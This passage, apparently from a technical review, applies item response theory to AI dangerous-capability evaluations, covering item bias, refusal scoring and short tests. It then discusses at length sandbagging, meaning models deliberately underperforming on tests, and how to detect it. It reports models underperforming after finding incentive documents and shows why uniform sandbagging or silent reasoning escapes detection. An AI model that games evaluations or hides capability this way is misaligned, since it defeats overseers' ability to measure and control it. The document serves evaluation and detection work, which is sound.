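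Discrimination varied between languages much more than difficulty did, which is a problem for short tests because they favour high-discrimination items. The researchers chose half of the MMLU items using one language, then used those items to rank held-out models in another. The median rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.88 for items chosen by the one-parameter model, 0.78 for the two-parameter model and 0.73 for the three-parameter model. On MGSM, it was about 0.95 or higher for all three.

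All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may be less sensitive to language. Still, an evaluator who calibrates hazardous biology items in English shouldn't assume that the calibration holds in Swahili.

### Model families

Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench. When they matched models on a single refusal score, 13 of the 398 items showed DIF on the Mantel-Haenszel test. They then matched models separately on direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. Only one item still showed DIF.

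A test that mixes several traits can produce this pattern. Suppose one company's models are stricter about copyright and another's are stricter about hacking. If a model from each company gets the same total score, the two will still differ on copyright items, and those items will look biased even if they measure strictness about copyright accurately. The researchers caution that matching models on estimated ability within each topic can also hide real DIF, because any difference between developers across a whole topic becomes part of that estimate. The items measure refusal, so the result doesn't show whether questions about hazardous knowledge favour either company.

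Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF between five open model families on five ordinary benchmarks. They kept the half of each benchmark with the least DIF, balanced by topic and difficulty, and used it to re-rank models whose uploaders played no part in choosing the items. The overall rankings hardly changed, but models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other often swapped places. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of these pairs reversed, compared with 18% for random subsets of the same size. Three other benchmarks showed a similar excess, but WinoGrande did not.

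No family gained on every benchmark. Two AI annotators compared items with high and low DIF without knowing which was which, and found no type of content that explained the difference. The low-DIF ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, since an item may favour a family because that family is better at the skill the item tests. The result matters most when a developer compares a new model with a rival or predecessor that scored almost the same.

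#### Preferences for certain answer letters

Models can also differ in which answers they tend to pick. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two versions of a Mistral model differed by only 17 right answers in total, but on one task the first did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the second about 35 points better when it was C.

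Luo and colleagues added a term to the IRT model for how well each model does on items with a particular correct answer, then ranked the models with and without it. Two models whose totals differed by 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions between the two rankings. With so many models in the ranking, a move that large may correspond to a small change in score.

In a separate experiment on four benchmarks, this pattern was stronger when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the option letters rather than the full answer texts. Reflection AI used letter probabilities to score the WMDP chemistry questions, so this bias could also affect quizzes on hazardous knowledge. Shuffling the options and averaging over several orders should reduce it. In a ten-item test with a fixed order, A could easily be the right answer five times by chance.

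### Reasoning models and hard problems

In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models do better on hard problems than their results on easier ones would predict. They used results from 66 models on 1,055 LiveCodeBench programming problems that already had human difficulty labels. First they estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only. Then they held that estimate fixed and checked whether models released since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, had an extra advantage on the hard problems.

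The newer models' advantage on hard problems was about 0.40 logits under the most conservative assumption, enough to raise their success rate from about 18% to 25%. A short test of easy and medium items would therefore underestimate their score on those problems by about 7 points.

The comparison groups models by release date, not by whether they had reasoning training. Of the 66 models, 52 are in the later group, but only 32 had reasoning training. Meng and colleagues report that the strongest reasoning models account for most of the effect, but they don't claim that reasoning training caused it.

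Agent benchmarks can't yet settle the question for hacking. Newer models usually run with newer harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results), so an unexpected gain on hard tasks could come from the model or the harness. The shift in gains towards hard tasks may also be much smaller than it looks. In METR's data on agents, a one-parameter IRT model with steadily rising ability reproduced most of the shift, because newer models had little room left to improve on the easy tasks.

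### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

Questions that some models saw during training are easier for them than for other models of equal ability. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) reports a similar effect in people. Of 471 people who took a well-known set of trick questions, 396 had seen at least one before. A likelihood-ratio test, with newly written questions as anchors, found that the old questions worked differently for people who had seen some of them (p = 0.025). The difficulty of one question was −0.51 for people new to the set and −1.63 for the others. If its discrimination were 1, someone of average ability would have a 62% chance of answering it correctly in the first group and an 84% chance in the second.

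An evaluator could check whether a model has memorised WMDP's public questions by writing new questions on the same topics and using them as anchors. Without unseen anchors, a model that had memorised the whole test would appear to have high ability. The error would usually be a false alarm, because leaked questions make a model look more dangerous than it is. A fixed short test is especially vulnerable to memorisation, since memorising ten answers could change the whole result.

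Questions with wrong answer keys can also reveal leaks, because a model that works out the answer should disagree with the key. To find such questions, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, added a ceiling, d, to the three-parameter model:

p = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

They fitted each item once with d = 1, so that success rises with ability, and once with d = 0, so that it falls. If the falling curve fits better, the answer key is probably wrong.

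Land and Bikel applied this method to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys, often because of automatic rules for labelling answers or errors copied from older benchmarks. However, GPT-5.4 judged which keys were wrong by combining the opinions of several strong models, so the check isn't independent of the models' own answers. A simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%. Land and Bikel also assumed that every key in GPQA, the expert science benchmark, was right, so their results give little evidence about auditing expert-level biology questions.

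Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (which scores other models' answers during training), agreed with the suspected wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the benchmark data, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but the answers alone can't show which.

### Refusals scored as wrong answers

On hazardous items, the largest source of DIF may be refusal. If a model refuses an item with probability r and the evaluator scores refusals as wrong, then

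P(scored right) = (1 − r) × P(right when it answers)

A model that would answer an item correctly 80% of the time but refuses half the time scores 40% on it. In an IRT model with a discrimination of 1, the item then appears 1.79 logits harder for the refusing model than it is. If the model refuses every hazardous item at a similar rate, DIF tests within the hazardous set will show little, and the model's estimated ability will be too low. Its refusals then look like inability, but anyone who removes the safeguard gets a model that is right 80% of the time.

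The wording of an item affects how often models refuse it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026) gave agents 61 legitimate biology tasks based on published research and 46 tasks with a hidden hazard. Most of the 16 combinations of model and harness refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The researchers think the filters react to alarming words. One legitimate task, for example, is to design molecules that bind to cobra toxin, which is similar to work on antivenoms. Two equally difficult items could therefore appear to differ greatly in difficulty when tested on a heavily filtered model.

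#### Separate codes for refusals

Wintermute and colleagues recorded blocks by the provider's filter separately from refusals by the model itself. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model refused only another 4%. The filter is outside the model, so its blocks give no evidence of what the model can do.

The remaining decision is how to count refusals in the score. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 40 items and gets 16 of the other 20 right.

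| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 40% |
| Leave them out | 80% |
| Treat them as unknown | between 40% and 90% |

Leaving refusals out of the score is safe only if the model would have done about as well on the refused items as its other answers predict. That is doubtful when it refuses the most hazardous items. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise dangerous biological sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76% of toxin sequences and 7% of benign ones. Excluding refusals instead of counting them as correct warnings changed the measured detection rate by about a factor of ten.

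Some answers are neither refusals nor full attempts. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, hedged on all 22 prompts close to a real hazard and refused none of them. A grader could mark a vague answer wrong when the model was withholding detail. Evaluators therefore need at least four codes: right, wrong, refused and evasive. They should also record provider blocks separately.

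Refusals can also make a correct answer key look wrong in an audit. If the strongest models have the strictest safeguards and an evaluator scores refusals as incorrect, success on hazardous items will fall as general ability rises, just as it does when the key is wrong. The evaluator could then delete valid items about the most dangerous topics.

#### Helpful-only versions

A helpful-only version is a copy of the model without the usual training to refuse. If the provider adds no filter, this version attempts nearly every item, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what the refused answers would have been. For a closed model, usually only the developer can supply one. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can train the refusals away, but careless training may also reduce ability.

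If the models used for calibration often refused hazardous questions and the evaluator scored those refusals as wrong, the estimated difficulty of those questions will be too high. A helpful-only model that answers them correctly will then appear more capable than it is. A developer that switches to helpful-only versions should therefore recalibrate on models that also answer these questions, or at least remove the old refusals from the data.

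### Small groups and short tests

DIF tests need many models in each group, and evaluations of hazardous capabilities rarely have them. If about half of the 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models in the HarmBench comparison pass an item, the standard error of the difference in log odds is √(4/21 + 4/11), or about 0.74. A real shift of 1.14 logits is about 1.5 standard errors, so a test of that item alone would detect it about a third of the time. Correcting for tests of all 398 items lowers that chance to about 1%. Detecting the shift 80% of the time on a single item would take about 50 models in each group.

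Even these figures are optimistic, because models from one developer aren't independent test-takers. Finding no DIF between small groups is therefore weak evidence that the items are fair. A model trained in a completely new way is at first the only member of its group, so nobody can tell whether an item is biased or the model has an unusual pattern of skills.

The tests also require results for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish them. This is difficult for hazardous benchmarks. Wintermute and colleagues, for example, published only two of their 107 tasks and restrict access to the rest. Developers could still share whether a model got each item right, got it wrong or refused, using anonymous item numbers. That would be enough for most DIF tests.

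A biased item shifts the ability estimate more in a short test because fewer other items dilute it. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each item correctly, all the discriminations are 1, and one item is 1.14 logits harder for this model's group. The table shows the average effect on the estimated ability, using a standard normal prior.

| Test | Effect of the biased item on θ |
|---|---|
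| 1,000 items | −0.001 |
| 10 items | −0.07 |
| 10 items, biased item has a discrimination of 3 | −0.26 |

The last row is closest to an adaptive test. The standard error of a ten-item test is about 0.4 to 0.5 here, so one biased item won't usually dominate a single model's result. But the bias shifts the whole group's results in the same direction each time the evaluator uses that item, while the random error varies from model to model.

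A longer test helps only if the biases differ between questions and partly cancel. If a filter blocks half of all questions that mention toxins, asking a thousand such questions gives the same wrong score as asking ten, but the score looks more precise.

### Tests made for humans

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular human population and check that its scores predict how those people behave. A language model isn't a member of that population, so the test items may relate to each other differently, and the trait being tested may not exist in the model in the same form. They compare giving a model a human test to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor might produce a number without measuring a pulse.

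Humans and models can get similar scores on a test even if it doesn't measure the same trait in both. On some personality questionnaires, half the statements are reversed, so a model that always picks the same option scores in the middle of the scale, close to the human average. To show that a test measures the same trait in both groups, researchers would have to establish measurement invariance between them.

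*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) is more favourable to IRT, recommending it for AI partly because it can compare systems that took different items. The two positions are largely compatible, because calibrating items on language models, as most studies of short tests do, removes the mismatch with the human population. But this calibration doesn't show what ability the items measure, or that it is the same ability in all models. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and only 303 in chemistry, so extra training in law could raise a model's average without making it more generally intelligent.

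They accept that benchmarks can still be useful for ranking models. Comparisons with human experts are harder to justify. A person who matched Claude Mythos Preview's score on the virology test with images would probably have years of laboratory experience, including skills the test doesn't cover. The model's score is no reason to assume it has those skills or could teach them to a novice.

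## Models that underperform on purpose

A fair test still gives the wrong result if the model deliberately fails some of the items. Dangerous-capability evaluations create a motive for this, known as sandbagging, because a high score can lead to extra safeguards, retraining or a cancelled release. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, use the term whether the developer or the model causes the underperformance. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, add that a developer could cause it by accident. For example, training a model to stop refusing might remove only its open refusals and leave it giving poor answers instead.

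In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) worked out what a rational agent would do if it wanted to take dangerous actions and knew about a safety threshold. In their simulations, the agent went through 50 test rounds, and the evaluator shut it down if its total danger score reached a limit. If it stayed below the limit, it could act freely afterwards. The agent's best strategy was to hold back during the test. With a lenient limit, it chose its most dangerous action for roughly the first 5 to 10 rounds and then switched mostly to safer ones.

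### A uniform drop looks like lower ability

Sandbagging breaks the IRT assumption that answers depend only on ability, because they also depend on whether the model is trying. Suppose a model lowers its performance by d units of ability on every item. Its chance of success is then

p = σ(a((θ − d) − b))

The true ability θ and the drop d appear only as the difference θ − d, so the likelihood of a set of answers is the same for every combination of θ and d with the same difference. A model with an ability of 1.34 and a drop of 1 has the same chances on the three items of the earlier worked example (79%, 62% and 21%) as an honest model with an ability of 0.34. Adding more items makes the estimate of θ − d more precise but doesn't separate θ from d, so no statistic calculated from these answers alone can distinguish the sandbagging model from a weaker one.

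Cruder strategies leave detectable patterns in the results. If a strong model fails half of all items at random, it passes only about half of the very easy ones, which an honest model with the same total score would nearly always pass. A model that lowers its log odds by the same amount on every item is also detectable in principle, because the same drop in log odds corresponds to different drops in ability on items with different discriminations.

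To estimate d, an evaluator needs a second measurement taken when the model was trying. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which the model answers data-analysis questions with or without a note saying that they belong to a dangerous-capability evaluation and that a high score will lead to the removal of capabilities. If the model tries its best without the note, the difference between the two ability estimates is d. If it holds back equally in both conditions, the difference is zero and the test misses the sandbagging.

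### Failing only the hazardous items

A model might instead do its best on harmless items and deliberately underperform on hazardous ones. Suppose its true ability is 1.5 in both areas, and the hazardous items have a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1. It would pass 62% of them if it tried, but it passes 18% if it performs as though its ability were 2 units lower.

An evaluator who forecasts the hazardous score from harmless items would predict 62%, which is 44 points above the recorded score. This prediction is badly wrong about the test result but right about what the model can do. How accurate a short test of harmless items appears therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants to predict the hazardous test score or the model's capability.

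The gap between forecast and score is a reason to investigate before accepting the low score. It doesn't prove sandbagging, because a developer who filtered hazardous biology out of the training data would see the same gap.

### Measuring how improbable a set of answers is

Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. Exam boards use them to look for cheating. The most common one, l_z, starts from the logarithm of the likelihood:

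l = Σ [xᵢ ln(pᵢ) + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

where xᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the value expected for an honest test-taker and dividing by the standard deviation gives

l_z = Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ)wᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), where wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

The weight wᵢ is the log odds of success. It is large and positive for easy items and large and negative for hard ones, so failing an easy item or passing a hard one lowers l_z.

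In the worked example, the model passed the two easier items and failed the hardest. Its estimated ability was 0.34, and its l_z is 0.9. If it had failed the two easier items and passed the hardest, its estimated ability would have been 0.13, not much lower, but its l_z would have been −3.1. (Three items are too few for a real person-fit test.)

In practice the evaluator has to use the estimated ability instead of the true one. The estimate has already adjusted to the answers, so they look less surprising than they should, and l_z varies less than a standard normal variable. As Sinharay (2026) explains in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, a test that ignores this raises too few alarms. The corrected variance is

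Σ wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − (Σ wᵢpᵢ′)² / I

where pᵢ′ is the slope of the item's success curve and I is the total Fisher information.

### The conflict with adaptive testing

When a model has a 50% chance of passing an item, the odds are 1 and the weight is ln(1) = 0. The item then adds nothing to l_z or its variance, because neither answer would be surprising. An adaptive test is designed to select such items. The table shows both quantities for an item with a discrimination of 1.

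| Chance of success | Fisher information | Contribution to the variance of l |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 92% | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.21 |

A test item contributes most to person-fit when the chance of answering it correctly is about 92% (or 8%). At either level, it gives less than a third of its maximum information about ability.

If the model has the same chance of success on every item, l_z can't show whether it failed precisely the hazardous ones, whatever that chance is. Suppose every item has the same discrimination and the model has a 70% chance on each. The maximum likelihood estimate of ability makes the expected number of right answers equal to the actual number, so the sum of xᵢ − pᵢ is zero. All the weights are equal too, so the numerator of l_z is zero whichever items the model failed. The corrected variance is also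 zero.

Real adaptive tests don't match items this perfectly, especially at the start, but Meijer and van Krimpen-Stoop (2006), in *Exploring new methods to detect person misfit in CAT*, report that the usual distribution of person-fit statistics doesn't apply to them. One alternative, which van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2000) describe in *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items*, is a running sum of x − p, the actual score minus the expected score on each item. The evaluator resets the sum to zero if it becomes positive. A sum far below zero indicates an unlikely run of failures. Each failure on an evenly matched item subtracts 0.5, so these items count fully.

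An adaptive test offers easier items after each failure, so an honest model would soon answer one correctly and end a run of failures. A model that fails every hazardous item on purpose keeps failing as the items get easier. The running sum should also help detect an agent like the one in Dyer and colleagues' simulation, which starts well and then holds back. According to *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* (2001), running sums detected misfit better than other statistics did.

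Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer also found that l_z stayed close to its normal distribution in simulated adaptive tests whose items gave partial credit, as many agent tasks do. An evaluator could therefore set the false-alarm rate correctly, but the result doesn't show how many sandbagging models l_z would catch.

A simpler remedy is to add a few easy items. If an honest model should pass each of five items 95% of the time, it fails two or more of them only about 2% of the time. A model that deliberately fails half of such items would fail two or more about 84% of the time. However, each easy item gives only about a fifth as much information about ability as one well matched to the model's level.

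### An audit with person-fit and past results

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested l_z on language models answering 196 HarmBench items. They used system prompts to tell the models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item, only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only to items containing a trigger phrase.

The team flagged a model if its l_z was below −0.87. One in ten of 171 ordinary models also fell below this value, so the false-alarm rate was 10%. (For a standard normal variable the cut-off would be −1.28, which would have flagged fewer.)

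| Where the model changed its behaviour | Runs flagged by l_z |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Items with the trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The algebra predicts the low flagging rate for uniform sandbagging. The rate would have been even lower if the instruction had shifted every item equally. When the prompt gave the model an incentive, 7 of 10 uniform runs were flagged, compared with 4 of 21 for the other two versions of the prompt.

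The second check compared the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. It caught 84% of the uniform runs, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of each kind of run. Either check can wrongly flag an honest model, so the combined false-alarm rate is probably above 10%.

These numbers are encouraging, but they come from an easy case. HarmBench measures refusal, so the models in this audit made themselves look safer, and their estimated "ability" rose, by a median of 1.69 units in the uniform runs. Hiding knowledge on a quiz is a different task, and a model has to identify the right answers to do it selectively. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that prompted models may be easier to catch than models that vary their answers more cleverly. With about 30 runs of each kind, the 90% figure has a 95% interval of about 74% to 98%.

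When the team repeated one version of the experiment with 100 items, the method worked about as well, catching all 11 runs that targeted one category. Tests of 10 or 25 items, which give the largest savings, would provide much less data for l_z.

Comparing a model's results with its past results can reveal deliberate underperformance only if the model was not underperforming earlier. This rules out new models, which have no past results, and can mislead when a model has always underperformed. A model's measured ability can also change for other reasons. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one model on a commercial service gave different answers than it had two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, when about 2% would have been normal. The provider may have replaced the model and kept the name.

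### Scores below chance

A model that deliberately gets too many multiple-choice questions wrong can reveal that it knows the answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from clinical neuropsychology, where examiners use it to identify patients who exaggerate memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers will guess, and on 40 four-choice questions a guesser gets five or fewer right only about 4% of the time. A much lower score means the test-taker recognises the right answers and avoids them.

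In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, 1,000 WMDP questions. It scored 58.6% normally and 15.6% when told to sandbag. The lower score is about seven standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing, which is strong evidence of hidden knowledge. A model that sandbagged to about 25%, or to just under a threshold, would not produce this evidence.

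Smaller models don't always score below chance when told to underperform. None of the results in *Below-Chance Blindness* was significantly below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the same three models on 2,000 ten-choice questions. When told to underperform, Llama 3 8B chose option E about half of the time, even after Cacioli rotated the options. Its accuracy was 72% when the correct answer was E and 4% when it was A. The other two models barely followed the instruction.

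Counting the answer letters a model picks takes almost no effort and requires no access to its weights. Cacioli warns that the signal may disappear in more capable models, which could choose wrong answers based on their content. He also warns that other high-pressure prompts might produce the same pattern in an honest model.

### The UK blind exercise

Taylor and colleagues describe an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute tested detection under more realistic conditions. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some evaluations. A second team had to find out which models sandbagged and which were honest. Each sandbagging model performed at full strength when its input contained a hidden password, so the first team could prove that the model had the ability.

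In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives their stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
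| Oak | sandbags on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. They probably exaggerated their confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence for a sandbagging model to count as found.

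The answers alone misled the investigators about two models, Cedar and Yew. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. Cedar was a much stronger model that answered like Llama 3.1 8B unless it was given the password. After the first phase, the investigators wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed and were 95% sure that Yew was hiding something. They expected a large model to be capable, so they read Yew's ordinary mistakes as deliberate. An evaluator who uses a model's size to guess its true ability could make the same error.

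The first team had also given two of the honest models, Baobab and Maple, odd habits to cause false alarms. Maple, for instance, sometimes switched languages while reasoning. In an earlier trial with simpler models and no such habits, the investigators caught one of two sandbagging models and accused no honest ones. The exercise covered only ten models and one team of investigators, so it can't give reliable detection rates, but it does show that a determined developer could hide sandbagging from investigators who read transcripts carefully.

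### Restoring performance by training

The most useful technique in the exercise was training on a single solved example. The investigators took one correct solution by a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that improved most on the evaluation. On Cedar, this always raised performance above the level the password unlocked. They ran out of time to try it on hacking tasks, but later analysis showed it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points.

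Oak's password raised the same score by only 13 points. Training therefore did more than remove the sandbagging, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much ability a model was hiding. Training also improved honest models. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so the investigators kept suspecting it of sandbagging. Picking the best of several trained versions by their scores on the evaluation itself also inflates the gains, because the best score is partly luck.

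Whether a model was hiding ability or only needed a good example matters less for a capability threshold than for detecting sandbagging. In either case, a developer who wants to know what the model can do should use its score after training. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on examples from the evaluation to remove possible sandbagging, rather than rely on detecting it. An evaluator could do this with a short test by training the model on one solved item and then testing it on others. This requires fine-tuning access, which outside testers often lack.

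The example has to come from a kind of task on which the model holds back. Cedar held back broadly, so training it on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. Oak held back only on hacking, and examples from reasoning and coding tasks didn't help. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either. If a model fails only hazardous items, the evaluator may therefore need a correct solution to a hazardous task, which takes an expert to write and is dangerous to keep.

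For a frontier model, there may be no stronger model to write the solution. Taylor and colleagues also caution that their password-controlled models may be easier to restore to full performance than a model that reasons about when to hold back. Such a model could perform well during training and still underperform elsewhere.

#### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues tried a method that needs no solved examples: they added small random numbers to a model's weights and checked whether its score improved. This noise should make an honest model worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt whatever causes the failure before it damages the underlying skill. For each model, they divided the best score with noise by the score without it. On WMDP, this ratio was 1.05 for an honest Mistral 7B and 2.48 for the same model told to sandbag. A classifier using only the ratio was right 96%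 of the time on models it hadn't seen.

A high ratio shows that something was suppressing the model's score, but it doesn't by itself show that the noise recovered any knowledge. One model had a ratio of 10.3 on multiple-choice science questions, so it must have scored below 10% without noise. On four-choice questions, noise that only made the model guess at random would have more than doubled that score.

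The method was much weaker on the models from the UK exercise. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they weren't, and the two sets of ratios overlapped a lot. Evaluators also have to test many noise levels, which takes a lot of compute for long agent tasks.

### Activation probes for deception

The UK investigators used probes to look for signs of dishonesty, rather than to predict whether a model will succeed, as the probes discussed earlier do. They trained linear probes on the model's activations as it processed true and false statements after being told to play an honest or a dishonest character. They then applied the probes to its answers on the evaluations.

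In the first phase, only the probes gave clearly raised scores for Cedar on many tasks. The scores were higher when Cedar was without its password than with it, even among questions with the same outcome. But the investigators didn't trust the scores enough to act on them. The probes also reacted to double negatives, a harmless habit of both Baobab and Oak, and the investigators had no clean way to correct for this.

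The probes didn't work at all on Oak. The investigators discovered this when they told Oak to sandbag and the probe score didn't rise. That check is worth running before relying on any deception probe, although a probe that detects prompted sandbagging could still miss another kind. The researchers later trained probes specifically on sandbagging, but these were no better than the general ones. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites similar problems elsewhere, with results that vary by model and transfer poorly between types of deception.

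### Activation probes for test awareness

A model that underperforms only on tests has to recognise them, so some researchers look for that recognition in the model's activations. Nguyen and colleagues trained six sets of probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate test situations from real use. The best probe in each set had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.83, compared with 0.58 for a classifier that used only prompt length. The probe figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best of 80 layers on the same data used for scoring.

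They then tried to undo the prompted sandbagging on WMDP by shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction. This recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about 2 of 43 points, so a direction that identifies tests doesn't necessarily control how the model behaves on them. Adding a sentence to the prompt that presented the situation as real use recovered 83%. Shifting other internal features, chosen for their apparent link to deception or testing, recovered at most 25%. Shifting a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 21%, so the 25% may have little to do with test awareness.

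Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a harder test by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol showed which prompts the model had recognised as evaluations. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using tools built on the original model.

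The best of ten linear probes had a median AUC of 0.66 across four benchmarks. A method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.72, and one that uses a second model to describe activations reached 0.63. On one benchmark, all three were close to chance. Each figure is for the best of many variants, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse. The symbol is also an imperfect label, since it mostly followed the format of test questions and rarely appeared in agent tasks.

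Evaluators can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show whether it recognizes a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute of two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

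A model can detect that it is being tested and still perform as well as it can, so test awareness isn't evidence of sandbagging. A probe for test awareness is more useful for improving the evaluation. If the probe activates on nearly every hazardous item, the evaluator can rewrite those items to look more like real use and check whether the score changes.

### Evidence from models nobody told to sandbag

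Most of these experiments used models that researchers had instructed or trained to underperform, but in a few cases models did so without an instruction. Tice and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 underperformed after finding a document about the consequences of a high score. In their own version, Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics problems but also showed it a developer's note saying that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well. The model underperformed, and adding noise to its weights raised its score by about half.

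These cases show that an incentive can be enough to make a model underperform on purpose, but the researchers placed the incentive where the model would find it. The cases can't show how often a model would hold back on an ordinary evaluation, and the models tested are about two years old. Between two recent Claude models, the rate of recognizing tests rose sharply, so old results are a poor guide to current models, even though recognizing a test doesn't by itself imply sandbagging.

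Taylor and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that models of the time probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training, but they gave no strong assurance. They argued partly that such models would have to use their visible reasoning to work out when and how to underperform, and that a monitor could notice it there. That protection is weaker for a model that can work this out without writing it down. It is also weaker for short tests that ask for a single letter, because the model then writes no reasoning to check.

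## Deciding when a short test can replace the full suite

A developer with an estimate from a short test still has to decide whether to run the full evaluation. On ordinary benchmarks, 16 chosen items predicted scores on held-out tasks with an average error of just under 7 points. Suppose a short test is equally accurate on a hazardous benchmark where a score above 50% would be a cause for concern. If the errors are roughly normal, an average miss of 7 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 7 × √(π/2), or about 8.8 points. For a model with a predicted score of 45%, the chance that the true score exceeds 50% is

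P(Z > (50 − 45) / 8.8) = P(Z > 0.57) ≈ 28%

If the predicted score is 30%, the chance is about 1%. So the same test can be good enough for a weak model but nearly useless for one close to the threshold.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* sets out one method for deciding which score is worrying. The evaluator runs tasks at several levels of difficulty and finds the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a preset value, such as 10%. In the two-parameter IRT model, the difficulty for a 10% rate is θ + 2.2/a. A low rate makes sense for attacks that someone can retry, because ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of at least one success. Threat modelling then determines which levels matter. If one way of carrying out an attack needs several capabilities together, a model that lacks any of them can't use it, but the evaluator has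 to rule out every other way before concluding that the model can't carry out the attack.

### Acting on the upper end of the range

Missing a dangerous model is usually much worse than running an unnecessary evaluation. Let p be the chance that the model is above the threshold, C the cost of the full evaluation and M the harm from a miss. If the full evaluation would catch the problem, it is worth running when

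p × M > C

If a miss is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary evaluation, the developer should run the full suite whenever p exceeds 5%. With the 7-point error, p exceeds 5% when the predicted score is above about 36%. Nobody can estimate M precisely, but a larger M always lowers the score above which the full suite is worth running.

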